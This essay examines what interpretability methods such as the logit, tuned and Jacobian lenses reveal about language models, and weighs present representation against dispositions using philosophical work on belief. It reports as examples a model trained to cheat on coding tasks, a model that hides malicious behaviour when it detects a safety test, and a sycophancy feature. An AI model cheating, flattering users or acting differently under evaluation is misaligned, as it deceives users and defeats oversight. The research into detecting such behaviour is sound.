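# Current content or tendency to speak: what interpretability methods show about a language model's internal representations

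## What is the difference between representing something now and being disposed to say it?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI systems, to explain what they do in terms people can understand. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, computes a very large quantity of numbers as it works through a text. Researchers make sense of these numbers by translating them into words, training a small classifier to detect some property in them, or changing them and seeing how the output changes. Reports of this work often say that it shows what the model is thinking.

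That description combines two claims that need different evidence. An *occurrent reading* is that a result shows what the model is representing and using during this particular computation. A *dispositional reading* is that the same result shows what the model, or one of its internal states, would tend to produce under some range of conditions. The difference is fairly obvious in people. A man who would lie to keep his job is not necessarily lying now, and he may not even be thinking about lying.

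The difference is easier to miss in language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic studied a model that had learned in training to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it an ordinary request, to write a function that checks credit card numbers, and examined its internal state just as the answer began. They used a decoding lens, which turns an intermediate state of the model into a ranked list of words. "Fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high on the list. For a comparison model without the training in cheating, the list had "code", "request" and "prompt".

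The model could have been planning, at that moment, to write fake code. But the same list could also appear if the model's state only made the word "fake" more likely to come up if the conversation turned that way, or if training had left a trace that shows at the start of any coding answer, honest or not. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of what the lens measures.

### Tokens, weights and activations

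Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A model's weights and activations determine each prediction. The weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next once training ends. An activation is a vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes for a given input at one token position and one layer, which is a stage of the computation. If a user gives the model a recipe and then a contract, the same weights will produce different activations.

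Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If h(ℓ, t) stands for the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + u(ℓ+1, t)

where u is the contribution of the next layer, which draws on the streams at position t and at the positions before it. At the start the vector carries little more than the identity of the current token. By the final layer it holds what the model needs for predicting the next one. A fixed matrix of weights, the unembedding matrix W, then converts this last vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

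z = W · norm(h(final, t))

Here "norm" is a rescaling step, and the scores z are the logits. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore about 7.4 times as probable.

The model's design ties the vector to words only at this last step. In the middle layers, the vector is a long list of unlabeled numbers, and decoding lenses use different rules to label them. The Jacobian lens, used in the credit card case, estimates how strongly an activation pushes the model toward each word, now or later in the text, on average over a thousand sample prompts. *Verbalizable Representations* describes the resulting list as words that the activation is "disposed to make the model say".

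### Dispositions and occurrences in philosophy

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that much of our talk about minds describes dispositions, meaning what people can do and are apt to do, and that we are wrong to take it as reporting hidden inner events. He compared this to calling a pane of glass brittle, which means saying how it would respond to a blow. The pane "may be brittle without ever being shivered". Alston (1971) quotes the passage at length in *Dispositions and Occurrences*. Similarly, for Ryle, to say that someone knows something is to say what he could do if the need arose, even if he is not doing it now.

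Philosophers of belief generally recognize both occurrent and dispositional belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this occurrently when the thought occasionally comes to mind, and only dispositionally the rest of the time. On a common view, the belief is stored in memory as a representation and becomes occurrent when Harry retrieves it for use in reasoning or planning.

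Belief can be explained without a stored representation. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that to believe something is just to fit, well enough, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so when it matters, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, feel surprised if she finds none, and infer that the fridge is not empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. A stingy host who keeps quiet about his beer still believes it is there, because his stinginess explains his silence and his other dispositions are unchanged. Ryle had made a similar point about the breadth of these dispositions with an example that *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* takes up. A person who believes the ice is dangerously thin will tell himself and others so, and will agree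 when other people say it.

This kind of account allows for people who fit only part of the pattern. In the same paper, Schwitzgebel (2008) describes someone who sincerely judges and says that the races are intellectually equal, yet often reacts as though they were not. This person is somewhere between having the standing belief and lacking it. So the inference is unsafe in this direction too, because what someone thinks at one moment can be a poor guide to how they will behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strict version of the view implies that a passing thought may not be a belief at all, since it only manifests the pattern that belief consists in.

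Robert Audi drew a further distinction in a 1994 paper, *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. A dispositional belief is one that a person already has and only needs to recall. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that the person does not yet have. Suppose a woman knows that there are eight planets, and someone asks her whether there are fewer than three thousand. She will say yes at once, but she worked that out when she was asked, since it would be odd to suppose that she had already stored that fact along with endless others like it.

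A mere tendency to have a thought is weaker still. Schiller's *Phenomenal Dispositions* describes a daydreamer who often imagines flying from his office on the back of a dragon. He is strongly disposed to have this thought, but he does not believe it will happen. Similarly, a model's tendency to produce a word does not by itself show whether the model takes something to be true, aims at it, or has merely encountered the subject often.

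Alston thought Ryle was wrong to assume that a disposition cannot also be an occurrence. His argument bears more directly on interpretability than any other in this literature. He separated a question about concepts from a question about the states they apply to. He defined a predicate as purely dispositional if applying it to a thing amounts to one or more statements about how the thing would react under certain conditions. A predicate is purely occurrent if it simply reports that the thing is doing or undergoing something at the moment. No predicate can be both under these definitions.

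A state that we can identify only by what it would do may also be something that is going on now, because a concept usually leaves out some features of what it picks out. People might understand electric current only as whatever shocks a finger on the wire, and the current could still be a stream of particles. Likewise, the fragility of glass has a basis in its crystalline structure. Alston observed that a window pane would shatter a little differently for every force, angle and point of impact, so anyone who counted each of these dispositions as a state separate from the structure would have to say the pane has infinitely many. It is more sensible to say that all these descriptions pick out one structure.

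### Are occurrent states in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights?

The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the distinction to neural networks. He discusses propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be, and his long-term hope is a running log of all the important ones in an AI system. Roughly speaking, he writes, occurrent attitudes are active at a given time, and a neural network's activations would encode them. An example is his judgment that France has won more medals than Australia, while he is actively making it. Dispositional attitudes are usually inactive but can become active, and the network's weights would encode them. His belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional because he holds it even while he is asleep.

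Chalmers distinguishes finding an active concept from finding a thought. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, a system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, even if the concept *fake* was active while the model wrote its credit card function, the model might have been representing fakery as something to commit, to avoid or to check the user's request for.

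A commenter in an online discussion of the paper objected to the weights half of the mapping. Chalmers allows that a system which believes some proposition *p* arguably also believes, dispositionally, "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, which gives it infinitely many beliefs. The commenter blamed the definition, which leaves out how much computation, and of what kind, it takes to turn a dispositional attitude into an occurrent one. One network might have *p* in its weights and, when a user asks about "*p* or *q*", retrieve *p* and run some general-purpose logic on it. Another might have a separate entry for "*p* or *q*" and look that up. Chalmers's scheme counts both as believing "*p* or *q*", but if an engineer removed *p* from both, only the network with the separate entry would go on answering yes.

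This is a good objection, and Audi's distinction can express it. One network has a dispositional belief that "*p* or *q*", while the other has a dispositional belief that *p* and only a disposition to believe the rest. Another participant in the discussion granted the quibble but defended the project, arguing that nobody yet knows how a description of circuits relates to a statement such as "this system is scheming against me". That is a fair reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't show that dividing activations from weights has solved it.

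Activations are less secure evidence of what a model is representing now than they seem. An activation is present now, since the model has just computed it from this prompt, but researchers very often decide what it represents by asking what it would cause. The Jacobian lens is an explicit example. *Verbalizable Representations* notes that an activation's effect on a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with the particular use that the concept has in that context. The researchers average over many prompts to keep the disposition and drop the use. So when the lens labels an activation from the current run "fake", the label summarises what such a vector would tend to do across a thousand other texts.

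Alston's argument fits this situation closely. The vector is an occurrence and its label is dispositional, and the two are compatible. The mistake is to infer from the vector's presence that what the label names is happening now. A bottle accurately marked "poison" can have the liquid in it now without anyone being poisoned. The model may still have been using the idea of fakery as it wrote, but showing this would require evidence about what the later layers did with the vector on that occasion, which the label does not provide.

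A language model uses its weights in every prediction, but particular information stored in them can lie idle. While the model works on a bread recipe, for example, it doesn't use the name of France's capital, though it would produce that name if the prompt called for it.

### Four things that go by the name "dispositional"

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for several properties, which belong to different things and show up under different conditions. At least four of these properties appear in work on language models.

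*Stored knowledge* is information held in the weights, whether or not it is active. A model that can complete "The capital of France is" still has that information while processing a bread recipe. A relevant prompt brings that information out, and the knowledge outlasts any single conversation.

A *verbal disposition* is the tendency of an internal state to make the model say a given word, now or later. It belongs to an activation, so it lasts no longer than the computation that uses that activation. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model wrote only the numbers. The Jacobian lens listed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model was therefore disposed to say words that it did not say.

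A *behavioural propensity* is how often the model would act in a certain way across situations. It belongs to the model as a whole, and one can measure it by counting the model's actions, without examining its internals. In another experiment, the same researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then began its answer with the option it had not preferred. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases and stopped there in 11%. Yet the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the Jacobian lens just after the unwelcome choice. From the lens alone, one would have expected the model to object, but it hardly ever did. Its verbal disposition here was contrary to its behavioural propensity.

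Some dispositionalists define belief in terms of dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states, leaving out conscious experience. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls this view narrow dispositionalism. It finds that almost all the theories of belief it surveys suggest that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires. One could accept that conclusion without knowing what such an agent was representing at a given token.

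The *response to intervention* is the change in output when researchers alter an internal state. Ablation, for example, removes a component or direction from the computation. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that the lens shows "fake" and "fictional" during some safety tests, apparently because the model has detected that the scenario is a test. Ablating the corresponding representations can bring out malicious behaviour that had been hidden. This experiment shows what the model does without those representations, but in the ordinary run they were present and the malicious behaviour did not appear.

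Evidence that a model has a behavioural propensity, a verbal disposition or a plan is weak evidence that it has either of the others. The model in the credit card case was designed to have a behavioural propensity to cheat, and the lens found a disposition to say "fake", but neither is a plan to cheat on the credit card function.

### When the test changes the disposition

The obvious way to find out whether a thing has a disposition is to supply the trigger and watch what happens, and for a long time philosophers built this test into the definition. Under what *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) calls the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* exactly when it would give *r* if it underwent *s* at *t*. On this analysis, a glass is fragile exactly when it would break if struck.

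Lewis thought that C. B. Martin had refuted this with an argument that circulated for years before Martin published it in 1994. Martin imagines a machine, the electro-fink, attached to a dead wire. The machine detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live. While nothing touches it, the wire is dead and has no disposition to shock anyone, yet you would get a shock if you touched it. The lack of the disposition is *finkish*, meaning that it would vanish if put to the test. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead on contact. In that case the disposition itself is finkish, and a person who touches the wire to test it will wrongly conclude that it was dead all along.

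Some readers protested that instantaneous machines are too fantastic to refute anything. Lewis answered that the machine need only be quick. Electrocution takes a certain current for a certain time, and a sensitive circuit breaker can cut the supply before that time is up. The live wire behind the breaker is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it, but anyone who does will survive. Lewis also described a glass protected by a sorcerer, who leaves it unchanged but will cast a spell to stop it breaking the instant anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of fragile glasses from the same production line, so it must be fragile too, even though it would not break if struck. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* gives the opposite case, a tough plastic cup that is not fragile but would break if struck, because the sorcerer would make it breakable at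 the moment of impact.

Lewis repaired the definition by adding a causal basis. A glass is fragile if it now has some intrinsic property B such that, if something struck it and it kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together cause it to break, with no other property of the glass needed to complete the cause. The requirement that the glass keep B rules out the sorcerer's interference. *Minkish dispositions* argues that this analysis also falls to counterexamples. Lewis's repair still suggests that we can learn about a glass's fragility by examining its structure as well as by hitting it, and examining it does not set off the sorcerer. Much interpretability research rests on a similar hope, that examining the causal basis can reveal what a behavioural test would disturb.

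Lewis also discussed a related case, which others call masking. The basis of the disposition remains throughout the test, but something else blocks the result. For example, an antidote can stop a poison from killing without changing the poison. The unspoken "BUT" in Sonnet 4.5 could be another example if some other part of the computation kept the model from saying it, but the experiment does not show whether that happened.

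Human beliefs can behave finkishly without any machinery. Schiller describes Tom, who has left his office keys in the cupholder of an exercise bike and is walking across campus to unlock his office. Tom's walk makes sense only if he believes that the keys are in his pocket. But if he thought about his keys, he would judge that they were not there. Schiller uses the case to argue that a belief cannot be a disposition to make the matching judgment. Asking Tom about his keys would also fail to reveal the belief. A friend who stopped him to ask where they were would get a true answer, but would learn nothing about the belief that had been guiding him a moment before.

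Asking a language model a question carries a similar risk. Each position in a transformer uses information only from itself and earlier positions, so adding a question at the end doesn't change the earlier activations. But the answer comes from later positions, which use information from the question. If a researcher asks the model what it is doing and it says "fake", the tendency to say so may have arisen with the question, like the current in Martin's dead wire.

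## What evidence would show that a model is representing something now?

If asking a model what it is thinking can create the tendency to give that answer, better evidence would come from its processing before anyone asks. Researchers can record every activation, but it is hard to decide what would make one a representation of, say, fakery. Chalmers explains that theories of mental content mostly appeal to two relations, information and use. Information concerns what causes a state, so a neuron that fires reliably when an edge comes into view carries information about edges. Use concerns the state's effects on later processing and behaviour.

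Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, because almost everything correlates with something else, and a model may never use most of the information in its activations. If information were enough, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, language models would face no special obstacle to representing the world.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

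Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into tests. She suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. A pattern here means the activations at one place in the model across all the inputs that make up a task.

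To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes in an activation and predicts the property, and check it on new inputs. With Z for the property and h for the activation, the quantity of interest is the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. If half the sentences in a task have plural subjects, H(Z) is one bit, and an activation that always settled the matter would carry that whole bit. A successful probe guarantees that the information is above some minimum.

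This sum makes no sense for a single activation, because a quantity that never varies cannot reduce uncertainty. Harding concludes that one activation carries information only relative to a way of decoding the whole pattern. So even the claim that a particular activation means "plural" depends on how activations vary across many other inputs.

To test for use, by contrast, Harding examines one input at a time. The researcher edits the activation so that probes for the property become less certain, changes information about other properties as little as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the edit moves these to 50% each, the model was probably using the subject's grammatical number. If the edit instead produces "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the output has changed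 but still distinguishes singular from plural. Limiting changes to other properties matters because one activation carries information about many of them, and a clumsy edit might disrupt the grammar of the whole sentence.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers instead correct an activation and check whether the model's performance improves. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, editing the activation until probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT rate the sentence as more grammatical.

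Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the misrepresentation criterion. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them, while someone who holds a perfect map the wrong way round will get lost. Errors in a representation are therefore too loosely connected to failures in behaviour for one to explain the other on its own. Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task, because having a map should help explain how a person travels between any two points in the city.

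Yetman's account requires that a representation support robust behaviour, which would persist under small changes in conditions, including conditions the system never meets. Dispositions are therefore part of what it is to represent something. An occurrent reading can accept this, but it also claims that the state is present on this run and is affecting what the model does.

### What would make a representation a belief?

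*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes stricter criteria because it addresses when a model internally tags a claim as true or false and relies on that tag. The criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all of which come in degrees.

Accuracy means that what researchers decode should mostly be true when the model ought to know the answer. A probe's success on settled facts is weak evidence. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took a published method for reading truth from activations and added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so they had found something that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences.

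Coherence means that the decoded beliefs should fit together. A probe that marks a sentence true should mark its negation false and give the same verdict on a paraphrase. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, a probe should mark exactly one of "The Milky Way has an even number of stars" and "The Milky Way has an odd number of stars" as true. But a probe that tracks some other property, such as what most Westerners believe, can also pass.

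Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. To test for it, researchers could, for example, train a probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from one study, in which the direction that marked truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

One proposed test of whether a model uses a representation is to change the internal feature thought to mark a statement as true or false, then see how the model's performance changes. If an edit moves "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model advising someone going out in the rain might recommend a newspaper instead. But the right prediction depends on the model's goal. A model that aims to deceive also benefits from true beliefs, but will act on them quite differently.

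Accuracy, coherence and uniformity describe how a representation behaves across many sentences. A model's representation of truth could meet all three criteria and still have no effect on a particular answer. Evidence that the model usually uses the representation would help, but a claim about one answer requires testing whether the model used it to produce that answer.

### Present, used, both or neither

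Information and use can come apart, so a finding about some subject X on a particular run belongs in one of four places.

| | The model uses information about X on this run | The model does not use information about X on this run |
|---|---|---|
| **The activation carries information about X** | One may claim that the model represented X and relied on it for this output. This is an occurrent reading. | One may claim that a decoder can recover X from the activation, but not that the model was acting on X. |
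| **No decoder finds information about X there** | One may claim only a response to intervention, until someone finds where the information is. | One may claim nothing about X on this run. The model may still have stored knowledge of X or a behavioural propensity involving it. |

In the lower left cell, a researcher edits an activation and sees the output change, but a decoder finds no trace of X. A model cannot use information from a place that lacks it, so the decoder may have missed the form the information takes, or the edit may have disturbed something else.

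Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers could use probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece on one square became white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Probes often find information that a model never uses, so researchers usually test for use with edits like this one, though the edits have difficulties too.

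A claim that a model uses information also needs to specify which outputs the information affects. Information that makes no difference to the next word may affect a word two sentences later, so a negative result covers only the outputs that the researchers examined. In the credit card case, the appearance of "fake" in the Jacobian lens might at most justify the upper row of the table, and it does not establish which column applies.

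Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, apply a stricter test to systems that do some of their reasoning in vectors instead of written steps. Developers often describe these vectors as thoughts that replace the text. Seddik and Fard put the vector where the written reasoning had been and measured how far the model's predictions for the following words drifted. Their score is

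R = 1 − D(vector) / D(nothing)

where D is the drift from the predictions that the model makes with the written reasoning in place, and "nothing" means leaving the reasoning out. A perfect substitute scores 1. They audited six methods, and the three that involve no extra training failed this test and three others. Those vectors did not encode the reasoning they were supposed to replace. The methods that train the model to reason in vectors were generally better substitutes. Good answers on the final task would not necessarily have revealed the difference.

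### Thought logging

Chalmers uses the term *thought logging* for keeping a running log of an AI system's attitudes. He hopes for such a log, which a program would compile from the computational facts about the system. In his chess example, the log starts with the goal of winning the game. It then records a judgment, with credence (degree of belief) 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, followed by the goal of making that move and the move itself.

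A log like this needs to record occurrent states, meaning those active at the time. A system may have infinitely many dispositional beliefs, so a complete list of them might never end. Chalmers therefore suggests restricting the log to active states, such as judgments. He also considers recording only the most significant attitudes, or searching for those that meet some criterion. Another reason to prefer active states is that a log of stored attitudes would hardly change during a game. The chess program has information about castling in its weights at every turn, so an entry recording this would not explain why it moved its queen.

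Existing tools provide weaker evidence. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes an activation as a short list of active features, many of which people can interpret. Connecting one to a running model would produce a log of features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, one such feature is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that one can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery in mind. A "sycophancy" entry in the log might therefore reflect either a character trait on display or an explicit goal of flattering the user, and the feature alone does not show which.

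### If belief is only a matter of dispositions

Dispositionalists can reply that nobody needs such a log to know what a model believes. In Robert Stalnaker's version, quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, people believe something when they are inclined to act in ways that would generally get them what they want if that belief and their others were true. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, holds that actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience entirely determine what someone believes. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) contrasts such views with deep accounts, which identify a belief with whatever causes those patterns of behaviour and experience. If Schwitzgebel is right, someone who already knew all of a model's relevant dispositions would learn nothing more about its beliefs from its activations.

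That may well be the correct view of standing belief. The columns of the table are still useful if it is, because whether an activation affected this output is a causal question that a dispositionalist can also ask. But anyone who holds that beliefs are dispositions and claims that a method has found a belief has to specify which disposition the method measured and under what conditions.

Which disposition a researcher measures can matter a great deal. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examines language models that form a belief about a rate by observing outcomes, reading a summary, being told the figure or having their activations steered. Models can give the same answer now but respond differently to new evidence. In one comparison, two questions had the same correct answer under the rules of probability, yet the models gave a stated rate so much weight under one question that no further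 evidence moved it, while under the other it counted for as much as 54 observations. A researcher who measured only the disposition to give the current answer would have learned little about the disposition to revise it. The tendency to say "fake" is narrower still, and is at best one of the many dispositions that, for a dispositionalist, together make up the belief that the code is fake.

### If several interpretations fit

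Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them, and assuming the system is rational, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built a test in this spirit. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that one number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief in that case. For a yes-or-no decision with probability P of a yes, their equation is

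ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + β · ln[z / (1 − z)]

where α and β are constants for each prompt. After estimating z from some of a model's responses, they tried to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outputs correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse.

This method can also track a belief over time. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then asked separate questions of copies that shared the same reasoning, and found that the model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned. This is good evidence that questioning a model, without examining its internals, can reveal something about its current beliefs. But z summarises how the model would respond to questions that come after the moment of interest, and many different internal states could produce those responses.

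Interpretationists have a harder objection to thought logging. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, draws on the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson to argue that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit everything about a system equally well, including its internal organisation. Then there would be no unique sequence of thoughts to log, and the entries would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or defend constraints strict enough to single out one interpretation.

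Probe results for the Othello network differ greatly depending on whether the interpreter labels pieces by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. An intervention on the network has the same effect under either description. The choice of description therefore doesn't affect the finding that an activation changed the move, but it casts doubt on the further inference that the network believed the square was black.

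### If internal methods need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current internal methods are too fragile to tell us which attitudes a model has. Their best example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the trial without believing it. Both states guide what she says, and both must be reasonably consistent, so an internal state in a model could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements whether it is belief or acceptance. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, since belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes.

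That comparison requires more than one run. Friedman and Duede propose that researchers vary a model's training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation, and observe what it does. They compare this to research on weakly electric fish. Biologists had been stimulating the fish with broad electrical signals, which turned out to serve mainly for communication. They tried narrower signals only after observing how the fish catch prey, and those signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

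This is persuasive about attitudes, and Friedman and Duede grant that mechanistic work is still worth pursuing. Behavioural testing has the opposite limitation. Suppose a model's advice changes with the stakes in most of the conversations researchers try. The researchers have learned something about how the model tends to behave, and perhaps that it accepts a claim it does not believe. To find out whether that claim influenced a particular piece of advice, they would still have to trace what happened on that run.

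## What does a decoding lens read: present content or future words?

Decoding lenses are the quickest way to inspect a single run because they don't require a second run, a trained classifier or questions to the model. The three in common use all end by applying the model's own unembedding matrix, which scores vocabulary tokens at the last layer. They differ in how they convert a middle-layer activation before that step, and this conversion determines what a word's high rank means.

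### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It involves no conversion at all. The final residual stream is the stream at a middle layer plus whatever the remaining layers contribute:

h(final, t) = h(ℓ, t) + u(ℓ+1, t) + … + u(final, t)

The logit lens leaves out those contributions and decodes the rest:

logit lens = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ, t)))

Softmax turns the lens's logits into probabilities, which give the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing. This assumption is mild near the output, because few layers remain. In earlier layers, the model may encode a word in a direction quite unlike the one the unembedding matrix responds to, and the lens then produces gibberish.

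### The tuned lens

Nora Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for this in 2023. For each layer, they trained a matrix A and a vector b that convert the activation first:

tuned lens = softmax(W · norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ, t) + b(ℓ)))

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The tuned lens therefore estimates the model's final prediction, using anything in the activation that correlates with it. If activations that encode "Mars" usually lead to the word "red", a well-trained tuned lens will give "red" for an activation that encodes "Mars". This is a good forecast, but the model may not have computed "red" yet.

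In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's forecast depends almost not at all on the activation. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that in these layers A is effectively the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and that without b the tuned lens gives nearly the same readout as the logit lens. Because b is the same for every input, it can add only a general guess about likely words.

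### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic released in July 2026, takes its conversion from causes and effects. Suppose someone changes a middle-layer activation by a small vector δ. The final residual stream will shift at that position and at later ones. At position t′ the shift is approximately

[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] · δ

The bracket is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the final vector changes as the j-th number in the middle vector increases. The lens uses an average of these matrices:

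J(ℓ) = mean of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

J-lens = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ, t)))

Anthropic used a thousand prompts, each with 128 tokens of text resembling the model's original training data. If J were the identity matrix, the formula would be the same as the logit lens.

For any given word, this comes down to something simpler. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the normalisation step divides every word's score by the same positive number, so a word's rank depends only on the inner product

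score(w) = d(ℓ, w) · h(ℓ, t)

where d(ℓ, w) is a fixed direction for word w at layer ℓ. The inner product measures how far the activation extends along that direction. Researchers can work out the direction for "fake" before they have chosen a prompt to study, and a new run supplies only h.

Using the score therefore means assuming that the activation's effects on this run match their average on other runs. The score is also an extrapolation, because the lens multiplies the whole activation by a derivative, which describes only the effect of a very small change.

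*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, explains why derivatives might do better than a map fitted by regression. A regression picks up whatever tends to follow when a model represents basketball, including associated ideas that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of strengthening that representation very slightly, which is too small a change to trigger the further processing.

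The two approaches may be closer than this suggests. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average derivative would equal the slope of the best linear prediction:

mean of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Here f(h) is the average of the present and later final residual streams, and Cov is covariance. The Jacobian lens would then also be a regression, but it would predict an average future state instead of the next word. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this error and find that it shrinks in layers closer to the output, so their description may be roughly right for later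 layers.

### Intermediate steps and final answers

Anthropic compared the three lenses on prompts that require Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out something it never writes. In one, the model has to get to "red" by way of "Mars". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 (on a scale where the first layer is 0 and the last is 100) it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards.

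The other examples are similar. When the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently, the Jacobian and logit lenses both gave "nine" before "seven", and only the Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below. The tuned lens gave the next letter for a protein written out as a string of letters, and the blank space at the line break for a rhyming couplet. Some of the missing steps did appear in the tuned lens's lists, but they ranked below its predictions of the output.

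A larger test used six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The researchers counted how often the right word appeared among a lens's top k words at any layer, then combined the results for different values of k into one score. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. The tuned lens trailed both. It recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. But the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network.

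These results are good evidence that the Jacobian lens often finds steps the model has to compute, and that it does something other than forecast the next word. Anthropic also found that altering this lens's directions affects answers more than altering the other two lenses' directions. But the scores only measure whether a lens finds the word the researchers were looking for, so a lens could score well while also listing many concepts the model didn't use. The invited review predicts "various false positives" and calls for more data on how often they occur.

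The lens's average includes effects on all later positions in a text, but most of the effect is nearby. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the derivative for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. These were mainly pairs where a position affected its own output or the next few positions, and pairs involving a few positions that affected many others or took in information from many others.

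They also built lenses from selected pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position where a needed intermediate concept appeared in the lens's top ten. The full lens averaged 18.7 across six tasks. A lens built only from each position's effect on its own output averaged 17.1, and one built from the remaining pairs averaged 15.0. Using only the fifth of pairs with the largest effects raised the count to 22.1. So in this model, the lens could find most of the intermediate concepts without information about distant words. The invited review, however, attributes most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens to later tokens, while Anthropic describes its own variants as fairly consistent.

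### One score for two different effects

A toy example shows what the averaging does. Suppose an activation has size 1 along some direction, and the model ever meets only two kinds of context, A and B, which are equally common. In context A, the direction raises the logit of "fake" by 2. In context B, it doesn't change that logit at all. The average effect is

½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1

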